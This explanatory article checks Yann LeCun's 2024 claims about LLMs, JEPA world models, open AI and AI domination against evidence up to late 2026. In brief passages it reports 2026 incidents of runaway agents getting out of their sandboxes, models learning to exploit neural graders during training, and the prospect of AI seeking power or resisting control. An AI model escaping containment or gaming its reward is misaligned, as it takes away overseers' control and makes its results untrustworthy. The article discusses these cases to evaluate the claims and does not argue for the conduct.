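# Yann LeCun's March 2024 Lex Fridman interview: how its claims about AI have held up

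## What LeCun claimed in March 2024 and how the claims are scored

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. On 7 March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman published an interview with him lasting two and three-quarter hours. Much of it was about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LeCun said that LLMs lack abilities that any intelligent system needs, and that a different design, which he calls JEPA, is a better way to build machines as capable as people. He also argued for releasing AI models openly and disputed the fear that AI will escape human control.

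At the time, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun* episode page. Some of what he argued for suited Meta. The company let anyone download its Llama models while OpenAI and Google kept their best models private, and LeCun's research group had just released V-JEPA, a system of the kind he recommended.

LeCun has since left Meta, where he spent five years as founding director of its research lab FAIR and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*. He told colleagues on 19 November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, according to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*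 (2026). AMI Labs is a Paris company that builds world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its website promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are controllable and safe. Apart from safety, these are the abilities that LeCun said in 2024 LLMs lacked.

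His opinion of LLMs has hardly changed. Brown University (2026) reported an April lecture in which he dismissed the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he still held in Seoul in October that they do not reliably understand physical laws. *AI for the Real World*, Gamble's account of a 2026 interview, reports that he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks handling symbols is much of the reasoning, though he made no such exception when he spoke to Fridman.

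The leading models of March 2024 were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3. Meta's Llama 2 was prominent among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Claude 3 never comes up in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, probably because the interview was recorded before Anthropic released the model on 4 March. LeCun mentions that Meta published V-JEPA "last week", which puts the recording in the second half of February. All these models came before reasoning models, which are LLMs that learn, largely through trial and reward, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

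### How an autoregressive LLM writes a sentence

LeCun criticized *autoregressive* LLMs, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and predict each token from all those before it. He explained this process in the interview (00:12:02 to 00:13:35).

Suppose a user types "The cup fell off the". Software splits the text into tokens and feeds them to the network. The network returns a probability for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to one. With invented numbers, "table" might get 0.55, "shelf" 0.25 and "roof" 0.02, with nearly every other token close to zero. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so "table" is the most likely result, but "shelf" comes up one time in four.

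If the program draws "shelf", it adds the word to the input and runs the network again on "The cup fell off the shelf". The network outputs new probabilities, in which "and" might have 0.4. The program draws again, adds the result, and repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

The chance of getting "shelf" and then "and" is 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.10. *Autoregressive* models treat a whole text in the same way, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out. For a text of three tokens:

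P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The bar means "given". Each further token adds one more factor, which depends on everything to its left.

Training uses the same prediction. Engineers show the network a stretch of real text, hide what comes next, and adjust the parameters so that the true next token gets a higher probability. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the other tokens become less likely, as LeCun notes later in the interview (01:26:24). Companies then tune the model further, for instance with human ratings of its answers, which changes the probabilities but not the loop.

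The network can also process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the limit was 4,096 tokens, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), or roughly three thousand English words. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless a person or program puts it back in. This is part of what LeCun meant when he said that LLMs lack persistent memory.

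He also based two of his arguments on the loop. One was that the model uses a fixed amount of computation for each token, and the other was that errors accumulate as an answer gets longer.

### What counts as an LLM

If a model released after the interview reasons well, one can conclude that LLMs have learned to reason or that the model is no longer an LLM. The second conclusion would protect LeCun's claims from almost any evidence. The programmer antirez accused critics of LLMs of drawing it when they described o1 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as "not just LLMs". He replied that R1 is purely autoregressive and predicts the next token like its predecessors. He could say only that the same was very likely true of o1, because OpenAI had not published its design.

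Here and in every later verdict, "LLM" means a neural network that is trained to predict text and answers by producing tokens. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of the field, gives much the same definition and counts both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as LLMs. A model still counts as an LLM if it has been trained further by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) or produces a long chain of thought. It also counts if it can take in pictures, since LeCun himself spoke of "LLMs that have some vision extension" (00:11:10).

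An agent is a model that acts in repeated steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. If the model chooses the steps by producing tokens, the agent's successes are evidence about LLMs, except where a tool does the difficult part.

Some systems are hard to classify because they have an LLM write many candidate answers and then use a separate network to rate them and pick the best. In their 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss such systems, which LeCun calls "no longer pure LLMs". He later calls them LLMs that use a very primitive form of search. In 2024 he had described the same procedure as running "your LLM" for every possible sequence (01:20:51). His usage is inconsistent, but the distinction between these systems and pure LLMs is sensible. Such a system is best treated as an LLM plus search, and its results do not show what the LLM could do alone.

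A model that writes one long chain of thought and then answers is still an LLM. This is consistent with LeCun's later remark to Gamble that chain of thought is an inefficient way of "coercing autoregressive prediction systems" towards reasoning.

The design he proposed in 2024 clearly falls outside the definition. It would search for an answer among abstract representations, improving a candidate step by step until a cost function gave it a good score, and only then pass the result to a simple autoregressive decoder to put into words (01:18:01). It differs from an LLM because it would find the answer before writing any tokens, so having a part that writes tokens doesn't by itself determine whether a system is an LLM.

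### The claims

The times below are from the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript; the chapter times on the episode page run several minutes later. The transcript contains some errors, such as "auto aggressive" for autoregressive and "JEPA light" for JEPA-like. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network that predicts an abstract representation of missing data. LeCun contrasts it with a generative model, which learns to produce the data itself, such as words or pixels.

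| Claim | LeCun's words | Time | Kind | Hedge or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs lack four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning | "They can't really reason and they certainly can't plan" | 00:02:47 | Description | "only do them in a very primitive way"; on intuitive physics, "at least not at the moment" (00:11:10) |
| Systems that plan their answers will have a new design | "the blueprint of those systems will be extremely different" | 01:13:37 | Forecast | "over the next few years" |
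| World models learned from video will be JEPA-like | "they're not going to be generative models" | 01:59:16 | Forecast | "My bet"; no date |
| Most AI will rest on open platforms | "vast majority of AI systems will be built on top of open source platforms" | 01:42:53 | Forecast | No date; he calls it the "inevitable direction of history" |
| Human-level AI is far off | "at least a decade and probably much more" | 02:05:37 | Forecast | Not before 2034 |
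| AI systems will not want to rule | "They're not going to have the desire to dominate" | 02:10:48 | Forecast | No date; he expects guardrails to need correction (02:13:09) |

The first claim is harder to classify than the table suggests. Taken literally, it describes the LLMs of early 2024. But when Fridman asked whether the primitive reasoning was "a fundamental flaw of LLMs", LeCun said "Yeah" before Fridman had finished the question (01:13:00). Elsewhere he limited himself to "the type of LLMs that we are working with today" (00:12:02). So he was describing GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but also making a claim about what their successors could become.

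### How to score them

LeCun often gave a description, a forecast and an argument together. They need separate scores because he could be right about GPT-4 and wrong about later models, and a forecast can come true for reasons unrelated to his argument. If LLMs come to reason well, that would refute the claim that they never could, but it wouldn't show which premise of his argument was false or whether GPT-4 could reason at all.

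The descriptions are judged by what the models of March 2024 did. The stronger reading, that the flaws are inherent to LLMs, is judged by later LLMs as well. An LLM that solves hard problems whose solutions were not in its training data would be evidence against his claim about reasoning. The test for planning must also use unfamiliar situations, because LeCun conceded that an LLM could plan a trip from New York to Paris, down to the level that words can describe, if it had trained on similar cases (00:48:31), but denied that it could plan for situations it had never encountered.

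To show memory, a model would have to keep what it learns in one session and use it in another. It also matters whether the model itself retains the information or a program stores notes and feeds them back. Correct answers about gravity are weak evidence that a model understands the physical world, since LeCun accepted that a model can learn from text that nobody reaches Paris by snapping their fingers (01:00:56). Better evidence would be accurate predictions of what objects do in unfamiliar scenes, or a robot that can work in a kitchen it hasn't seen before.

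The forecast of a new blueprint is fairly easy to test. It fails if the leading reasoning systems in the few years after the interview are autoregressive LLMs with extra training. The bet on JEPA fails if world models that generate video or pixels prove better for planning and controlling robots.

LeCun's claim about open platforms would be weaker if most AI systems came to depend on closed models. His forecast about human-level AI would be wrong if one system showed the whole range of human abilities before 2034, and it cannot be confirmed until then. The evidence against his claim about the desire to dominate would be an AI system that sought power or resisted control when neither its instructions nor its assigned task explained the behaviour.

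Each claim then gets one of four verdicts, on the evidence up to December 2026:

- **Held up**: the evidence agrees with what LeCun said, hedges included.
- **Failed**: the evidence contradicts it even with the hedges.
- **Partly right**: one part of the claim stands and another does not, or he had the direction right and badly misjudged the degree.
- **Still open**: the date has not arrived, or the evidence cannot yet decide the matter.

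We can use LeCun's later statements to clarify what he meant in 2024, but not to add exceptions. The exception he later made for coding and mathematics therefore reflects his present view and does not narrow the original claim. "Very primitive" also needs a clear standard, since a critic could apply it to any achievement. Human performance is a reasonable one, so a model that matches trained professionals on difficult and unfamiliar problems is not reasoning in a very primitive way.

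Claims with no date are hard to score because they could always come true later. If closed models dominate in 2026, LeCun can say that the open future has yet to arrive, and he could say the same in 2036. The trend since 2024 is still evidence, and a strong trend against his forecast should lower confidence in it, but scoring it as "failed" would usually overstate the evidence.

A claim is also hard to score when it lacks a measure. "The vast majority of AI systems" could refer to the number of products developers build, the number of people who use them, or the money they earn. If thousands of small companies adapt open models while most of the public uses a few closed chatbots, the answer depends on which measure one chooses.

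The claim about domination has no date or measure attached. A desire can only be inferred from behaviour, and the same behaviour may have a more ordinary explanation. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about that year's incidents with runaway agents. He blamed badly built sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". An incident would count against his claim only if it ruled out that explanation.

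## Reasoning and planning: o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3 and agents

LeCun's two technical arguments, that LLMs use a fixed amount of computation per token and that their errors accumulate, rest on the fact that LLMs generate one token at a time, so they should apply to later LLMs as much as to GPT-4.

### Fixed computation per token

A network with a fixed number of layers does about the same amount of computation for each token it generates, commonly estimated at two arithmetic operations per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore performs about 14 billion operations per token, or 280 billion for a 20-token answer, however hard the question is. LeCun pointed out that people spend longer on harder problems (01:11:31).

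He added in the same answer that total computation grows with the number of tokens, and reasoning models use this. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 20-token answer, it uses about 500 times as much computation as it would to give the answer alone. The working also lets it do more steps in sequence. A single run of the network has only as many successive steps as the network has layers, but each token becomes input to the next run. A model multiplying two long numbers can therefore write down the partial products and then add them.

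This answers the objection only if the model writes more for harder questions. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro two versions of the same planning puzzles, one with meaningful names and one with random strings in their place. The model wrote substantially longer chains of thought for the random strings, and sometimes hit the 65,536-token limit.

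### Accumulating errors

Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, independently of the other tokens. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is then:

P(acceptable after n tokens) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001, the chance of an answer staying correct is 37% at 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% at 10,000, so the long chains that supply extra computation would also make a correct answer very unlikely. LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" (01:06:29), but he still concluded that nonsense becomes exponentially more likely with length.

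The formula also leaves no way back from a mistake. Let r be the probability, at each token, that a model which has gone wrong returns to a correct line of argument, and let pₙ be the chance that it is on track after n tokens. Then:

pₙ₊₁ = pₙ(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ)r

This is LeCun's formula when r = 0, but with any recovery, pₙ settles at r / (r + e). For example, with invented values of 0.001 for e and 0.01 for r, the model is on track 91% of the time at both 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. In a mathematics problem only the final answer counts, so a wrong line that the model later withdraws only adds time.

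METR, a research group that tests AI agents, times skilled people on software and research tasks. It then estimates an agent's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes those people when the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. The philosopher Toby Ord's May 2025 paper, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens, and it implies that an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

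Ord gave up the hypothesis nine months later. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k. The risk of failure is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task proceeds if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. If an agent and a person each complete half of all one-hour tasks, these values imply that the agent completes about 20% of four-hour tasks and the person 31%, where a constant risk would give 6%.

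Longer tasks are harder for agents, more so than for people, but success does not fall exponentially with length. The falling risk of failure during a task does not prove that agents correct themselves, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a similar curve. k has also barely changed as models have improved, which is a little discouraging. The gains have come from a lower risk of failure at every stage of a task.

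Those gains have been large. In the data Ord first used, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Estimates for the strongest agents are the least certain because, even after METR updated its tasks in January 2026, it had relatively few that the latest models could not do (METR, 2026).

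### The new blueprint

LeCun expected that "over the next few years" many systems would plan their answers, but with a design very unlike that of an autoregressive LLM (01:13:37). The first part came true within about six months. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it the following April. An early version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to be unsolvable by memorisation, and 87.5% with far more computation.

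Neither model is good evidence about the blueprint. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to train them to reason in a chain of thought, but it did not publish their architecture, size, training data or rewards, and showed users only summaries of the chains.

The Chinese company DeepSeek did explain its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, which started as an ordinary LLM, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared each result with the known one, or ran the code against tests, and rewarded correct answers. It gave a further reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer. Each answer i then received a score relative to its group:

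Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, leaving aside the reward for format. Training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason. It also avoided using a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders.

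During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average human competitor's. Its answers grew steadily longer, and both length and accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its chains of thought. If the model could never recover from an error, getting 77.9% of 10,000-token answers right would require it to make no more than about one error per 40,000 tokens. R1-Zero doesn't need to be that precise because it goes back over its work.

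R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and further training on general tasks.

These results weaken the case for LeCun's advice to minimise reinforcement learning, which he called "incredibly inefficient in terms of samples" (01:30:08). He was right that it is inefficient, since R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers in training, at 512 per step for 10,400 steps. But anyone who followed his advice in 2024 would have missed the training method that turned an LLM into a reasoning model.

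LeCun's wider recipe has held up better. He wanted a system to learn good representations by prediction first, then use reinforcement learning only for adjustments. Salvatore Sanfilippo, known as antirez, argued that this is roughly what happened. He pointed to s1, a model that learned to solve non-trivial mathematical problems from only about 1,000 examples of reasoning, and inferred that ordinary next-word training had already supplied most of what the model needed, though LeCun had not expected text to be enough for that.

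### Are reasoning models still LLMs?

LeCun told Manyika in the journal *Daedalus* that systems that generate many answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Some of the most impressive systems work this way. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises how OpenAI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Roughly 10,000 agents worked at once and took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution. Formalising and checking it in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, the search used about a century of agent time, so LeCun's 2024 description of generating and selecting as "horribly inefficient" (01:20:51) seems fair enough. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has questioned whether private sessions that he and a colleague held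 with OpenAI's coding tool informed the result, so it is uncertain whether the agents found it unaided.

But R1 writes one chain of thought and then answers, and no second network rates the chain. DeepSeek also tried taking the most common answer from several attempts, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score to 86.7%. That is 71 points above the untrained model's score, and 62 of those points came without voting.

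LeCun told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a system able to devote more resources to harder problems would not work by autoregressive prediction of tokens (01:15:13). R1 devotes more resources to harder problems, and it does work by autoregressive prediction. It arguably searches within its chain of thought, since it makes false starts and abandons them. LeCun might reply that this is still search among tokens, and clumsy. That would be a reasonable complaint about efficiency, but it would not make his forecast correct.

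### Planning in words and code

LeCun also said that an LLM produces one token after another "without planning the answer" (00:16:29). Anthropic's researchers tested something close to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), which traces the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, its network represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Claude 3.5 Haiku is an ordinary LLM without reasoning training, so producing one token at a time does not rule out planning ahead, though this plan was very short, reaching only to the end of the next line.

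Corrêa and colleagues tested much longer ones. A planning puzzle specifies a starting state, a goal and the permitted actions, such as loading a package onto a truck and driving it to another city. They generated 360 new puzzles in eight families from a 2023 planning competition, gave the models no tools, and used a program to check each plan. They then replaced every name with a random string. This doesn't affect a conventional planning program, but a model that relies on familiar words should fail.

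| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, so the results support what LeCun said about the models of early 2024. But they are strong evidence against the view that no LLM could do better.

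Gemini's ability to recognise some of the puzzles under their disguise explains little of its success. Its chains of thought show that it consistently identified four of the eight families from their structure, but with the disguise it solved seven fewer puzzles across those four families and seven fewer across the four it never identified. The computing resources required are a stronger reason for scepticism. The conventional planners typically need seconds on one processor core, while R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. Conventional planners also remain decisively better at finding the shortest plan.

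Planning ability also varies between models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) used PlanBench, an easier set that also includes disguised puzzles. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with the paper's own method, which solved every puzzle in three of the four groups.

In software, agents now complete plans that take days. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated the Bun project's roughly 535,000 lines of code into the programming language Rust in 11 days. A translation is easier to plan than a new program, because the original defines the goal and gives the agent something to check its work against.

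LeCun told Gamble in 2026 that LLMs are "never going to get there" on everyday tasks that need common sense and planning, and that a reliable agent must predict the consequences of its actions before it acts. Programming may be unusually forgiving of poor predictions, because an agent can run the code, see what breaks and undo the change. A robot can't undo dropping a glass, so claims about physical planning need separate evidence.

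### The Riemann hypothesis and ordinary work

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. No model could have copied the proof from its training data. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof-checkers the next day.

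How much of it was Claude's work is in dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge. By his account, Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting and steered Claude to the corresponding case. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His example is Claude's surprising choice about the length of a chain of constructions central to the argument.

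The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, since an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. The mathematician Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Others doubt how much anyone can learn from it. Alpöge published no version in ordinary mathematical prose, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of such a version at 60,000 pages.

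Marcus is probably right that Alpöge's guidance was essential, but this matters less for LeCun's claim than it may seem. A student who needs a supervisor to choose the approach but then gets further than the supervisor could is not reasoning in a "very primitive way". In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun compares scientists and future AI systems to PhD advisers and their students, and allows that the systems may be better at solving individual problems.

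His other defence is that he now makes an exception for symbolic work such as mathematics and code. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, had pressed him on this in a debate that The Decoder reported, pointing to Olympiad problems that models solved without having seen them in training. The exception has some basis in the 2024 interview, where LeCun cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess and integrals are easy for computers but everyday physical skills are hard (00:08:55). But it contradicts another part of the interview, where he used mathematics to illustrate thinking that has "absolutely nothing to do with language" (00:15:23), the kind he said LLMs lacked.

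Whether a task involves symbols may also be a poor guide to whether models can do it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model did any of the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its staff, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to settle for their first attempt, had trouble telling which findings mattered, and preferred their own work to better work by people. A research report is a sequence of symbols just as a proof is, but a computer can check a proof, which makes it easy to reward a model for getting one right. Nobody has an equally easy way to test whether a report picked out the important result.

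### Verdicts

LeCun was right that the LLMs of March 2024 reasoned and planned poorly. His stronger claim, that these weaknesses are inherent to LLMs, has not held up for reasoning or for planning in words and code. LLMs' weak judgement in research work is a serious limitation, but he did not say that they would reason well only where someone could check the answer.

His technical arguments were partly right. Computation per token is roughly fixed, and models do fail more often on long tasks, but neither fact prevents a model from thinking longer or recovering from a mistake.

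LeCun's forecast of an "extremely different" blueprint failed. Systems that work out an answer before giving it arrived on his schedule, but at least one of the leading ones, R1, was an autoregressive LLM with extra training. The secrecy around o1 and o3 doesn't change this, since R1 shows that the old blueprint was enough. A design that searches in an abstract space might still be cheaper or better, but that is a different forecast.

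## Memory, the physical world and JEPA

LeCun also said that LLMs lack persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. Whether his claim about memory has held up depends mostly on what counts as remembering.

### What counts as memory

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that she is allergic to nuts, then asks it for a recipe on Friday. If she is still in the same conversation, her earlier message may be in the context window, where the model can use it. LLMs could do this in 2024, but it isn't persistent memory, because the information is lost when the conversation ends.

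A program can also save a note about the allergy in a file or database and put it back into the model's input on Friday. OpenAI began testing such a feature in ChatGPT in February 2024, about when LeCun recorded the interview. Coding agents keep notes on a project and read them when a new session starts. This kind of memory fails if the model doesn't write the right note or the program doesn't find it.

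Finally, training could change the model's parameters so that it could account for the allergy without a note. Companies ordinarily retrain their models between releases, and the parameters stay fixed while people use the chatbot. An agent can accumulate a year of notes about a codebase without a change in its parameters.

LeCun's claim about memory was partly right. He asked for "the ability to remember and retrieve things" (00:02:47) without specifying where the information should be kept. An LLM with stored notes can do both, however clumsily, so in this sense his claim failed. It held up for the context window, which was never persistent, and for the parameters, which don't ordinarily learn from use.

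### Counting bytes

LeCun's main reason for thinking that LLMs can't understand the physical world is that text contains too little information about it. He compared the training data of an LLM with what a child sees (00:04:08):

- Text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes
- A four-year-old's vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun rounded the second figure to 10¹⁵, which makes it 50 times the first. His arithmetic is right. His estimate that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the text is also right, assuming about 250 words a minute. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still making the comparison in Paris in July 2026.

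Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more knowledge than a byte of video (00:05:57). LeCun later agreed but said that compressed data is harder to learn from (00:32:57). A network that learns by prediction needs redundancy, meaning parts of the data that it can work out from other parts. Video has plenty of redundancy. For example, a cup on the table now will usually still be there a moment later.

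This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with what LeCun told Manyika in 2026. He said that learning by prediction had turned out to be much harder with video than with text, and that its success with text had surprised him. So even if redundancy gives a network more to learn, it evidently doesn't make the learning easy.

A signal's byte count sets an upper limit on how much information it can contain, but doesn't show how much of that information is useful or how much a given learner will extract. For example, an hour of film of a blank wall has far more bytes than a physics textbook but much less useful information.

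LeCun's own research illustrates the problem. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a model he helped develop at Meta, which learned from over a million hours of video. At 256 × 256 pixels, three bytes per pixel and four frames per second, the video comes to nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than twice what the child has seen. Yet robots that use the model still fail at things a four-year-old finds easy, such as moving a box across a table.

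LeCun could reply that children also touch things, and he did say that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision (01:05:04). The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) takes a similar view. But if what's missing is touch or the chance to act, the number of bytes is not the main issue.

### How a JEPA learns

A JEPA learns from video by filling in gaps, but it never draws the missing pixels. During V-JEPA 2's training, a program hides parts of a clip. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers called representations, while a second encoder does the same for the whole clip. A third network, the predictor, then uses the output of the first encoder to guess what the second encoder produced for the hidden parts. The training error is the distance between the guess and the target:

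error = ‖P(E(x), m) − E′(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the whole clip, m marks the hidden positions, E and E′ are the encoders, and P is the predictor. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. If the guess is (0.2, 0.9) and the target is (0.3, 0.7), the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

LeCun gave the example of leaves moving on a windy day (00:29:02). A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf, but the encoder in a JEPA can leave out the leaves' exact positions and keep only the fact that they are moving.

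The danger is that the encoder will leave out everything. If both encoders produced (0, 0) for every clip, the prediction error would always be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this *collapse*. To prevent it, V-JEPA 2 uses the error to train only the first encoder and the predictor. The second encoder's parameters are a slow-moving average of the first one's.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses a different safeguard. It adds a penalty unless the representations of different images are spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, so the encoder can't give every image the same representation. Even so, the model partly collapsed on robot videos filmed in many places. The encoder kept the easily predicted background but dropped the moving robot arm, and the model's plans were useless. The remedy was to train another network to infer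 the robot's action from two successive representations.

This is a problem for the theory behind JEPA. LeCun expects the encoder to discard details that are unpredictable and therefore unimportant, but the robot arm was hard to predict and mattered most.

To plan, the model must also predict the effects of actions. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This predictor estimates the representation of the next frame from the current representation, the arm's position and a possible movement. The researchers call the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

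A person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The program samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far each result is from the representation of the goal. It then samples new movements near the best ones and repeats this ten times. The arm makes the chosen movement, the camera takes a new picture, and planning starts again. LeCun had described this procedure to Fridman and noted that engineers have planned rocket trajectories the same way since the 1960s (00:43:41), but the robot's learned model of the world is new.

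### Tests of intuitive physics

LeCun mentioned preliminary signs that V-JEPA could tell possible videos from impossible ones (00:40:00). The full results appeared in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored.

The method for testing V-JEPA comes from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. The model processes two videos that are the same except that one breaks a physical rule. For example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. V-JEPA predicts the representations of the coming frames, and its prediction error is the measure of surprise. The model passes if the impossible video produces the larger error, so guessing would score 50%.

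V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the leading LLMs when LeCun spoke, and a model that predicts pixels both did only slightly better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video, about 12 days of a small child's waking life, still beat chance on IntPhys. This supports LeCun's view that models can learn well from video, though it also suggests that they don't need 10¹⁵ bytes of it to learn some physics.

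The comparison with LLMs is a little unfair because Garrido and colleagues measured V-JEPA's surprise directly but had to ask Gemini in words which video was impossible. V-JEPA did no better than an untrained network on some physical concepts, including solidity and collisions. Garrido and colleagues caution that their results don't show that LLMs or pixel predictors can never learn intuitive physics.

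AI models in general did worse on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test from Meta. It used more complex and varied scenes to test whether models expect objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and not pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most of the models were at chance. According to Reka's *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, multimodal LLMs can recite the laws of physics but "donʼt fully grasp object permanence" or how objects collide.

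These results support what LeCun said about the LLMs of early 2024. They are weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, because LLMs have improved enormously at other tasks since IntPhys 2 came out in June 2025. Researchers evidently still think the question is worth testing, as *DominoBench* (2026), a test of multi-step physical reasoning from still images, appeared in November.

### Robot arms

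Assran and colleagues tried V-JEPA 2-AC in two labs that were not in its training data. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. But the researchers helped by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination.

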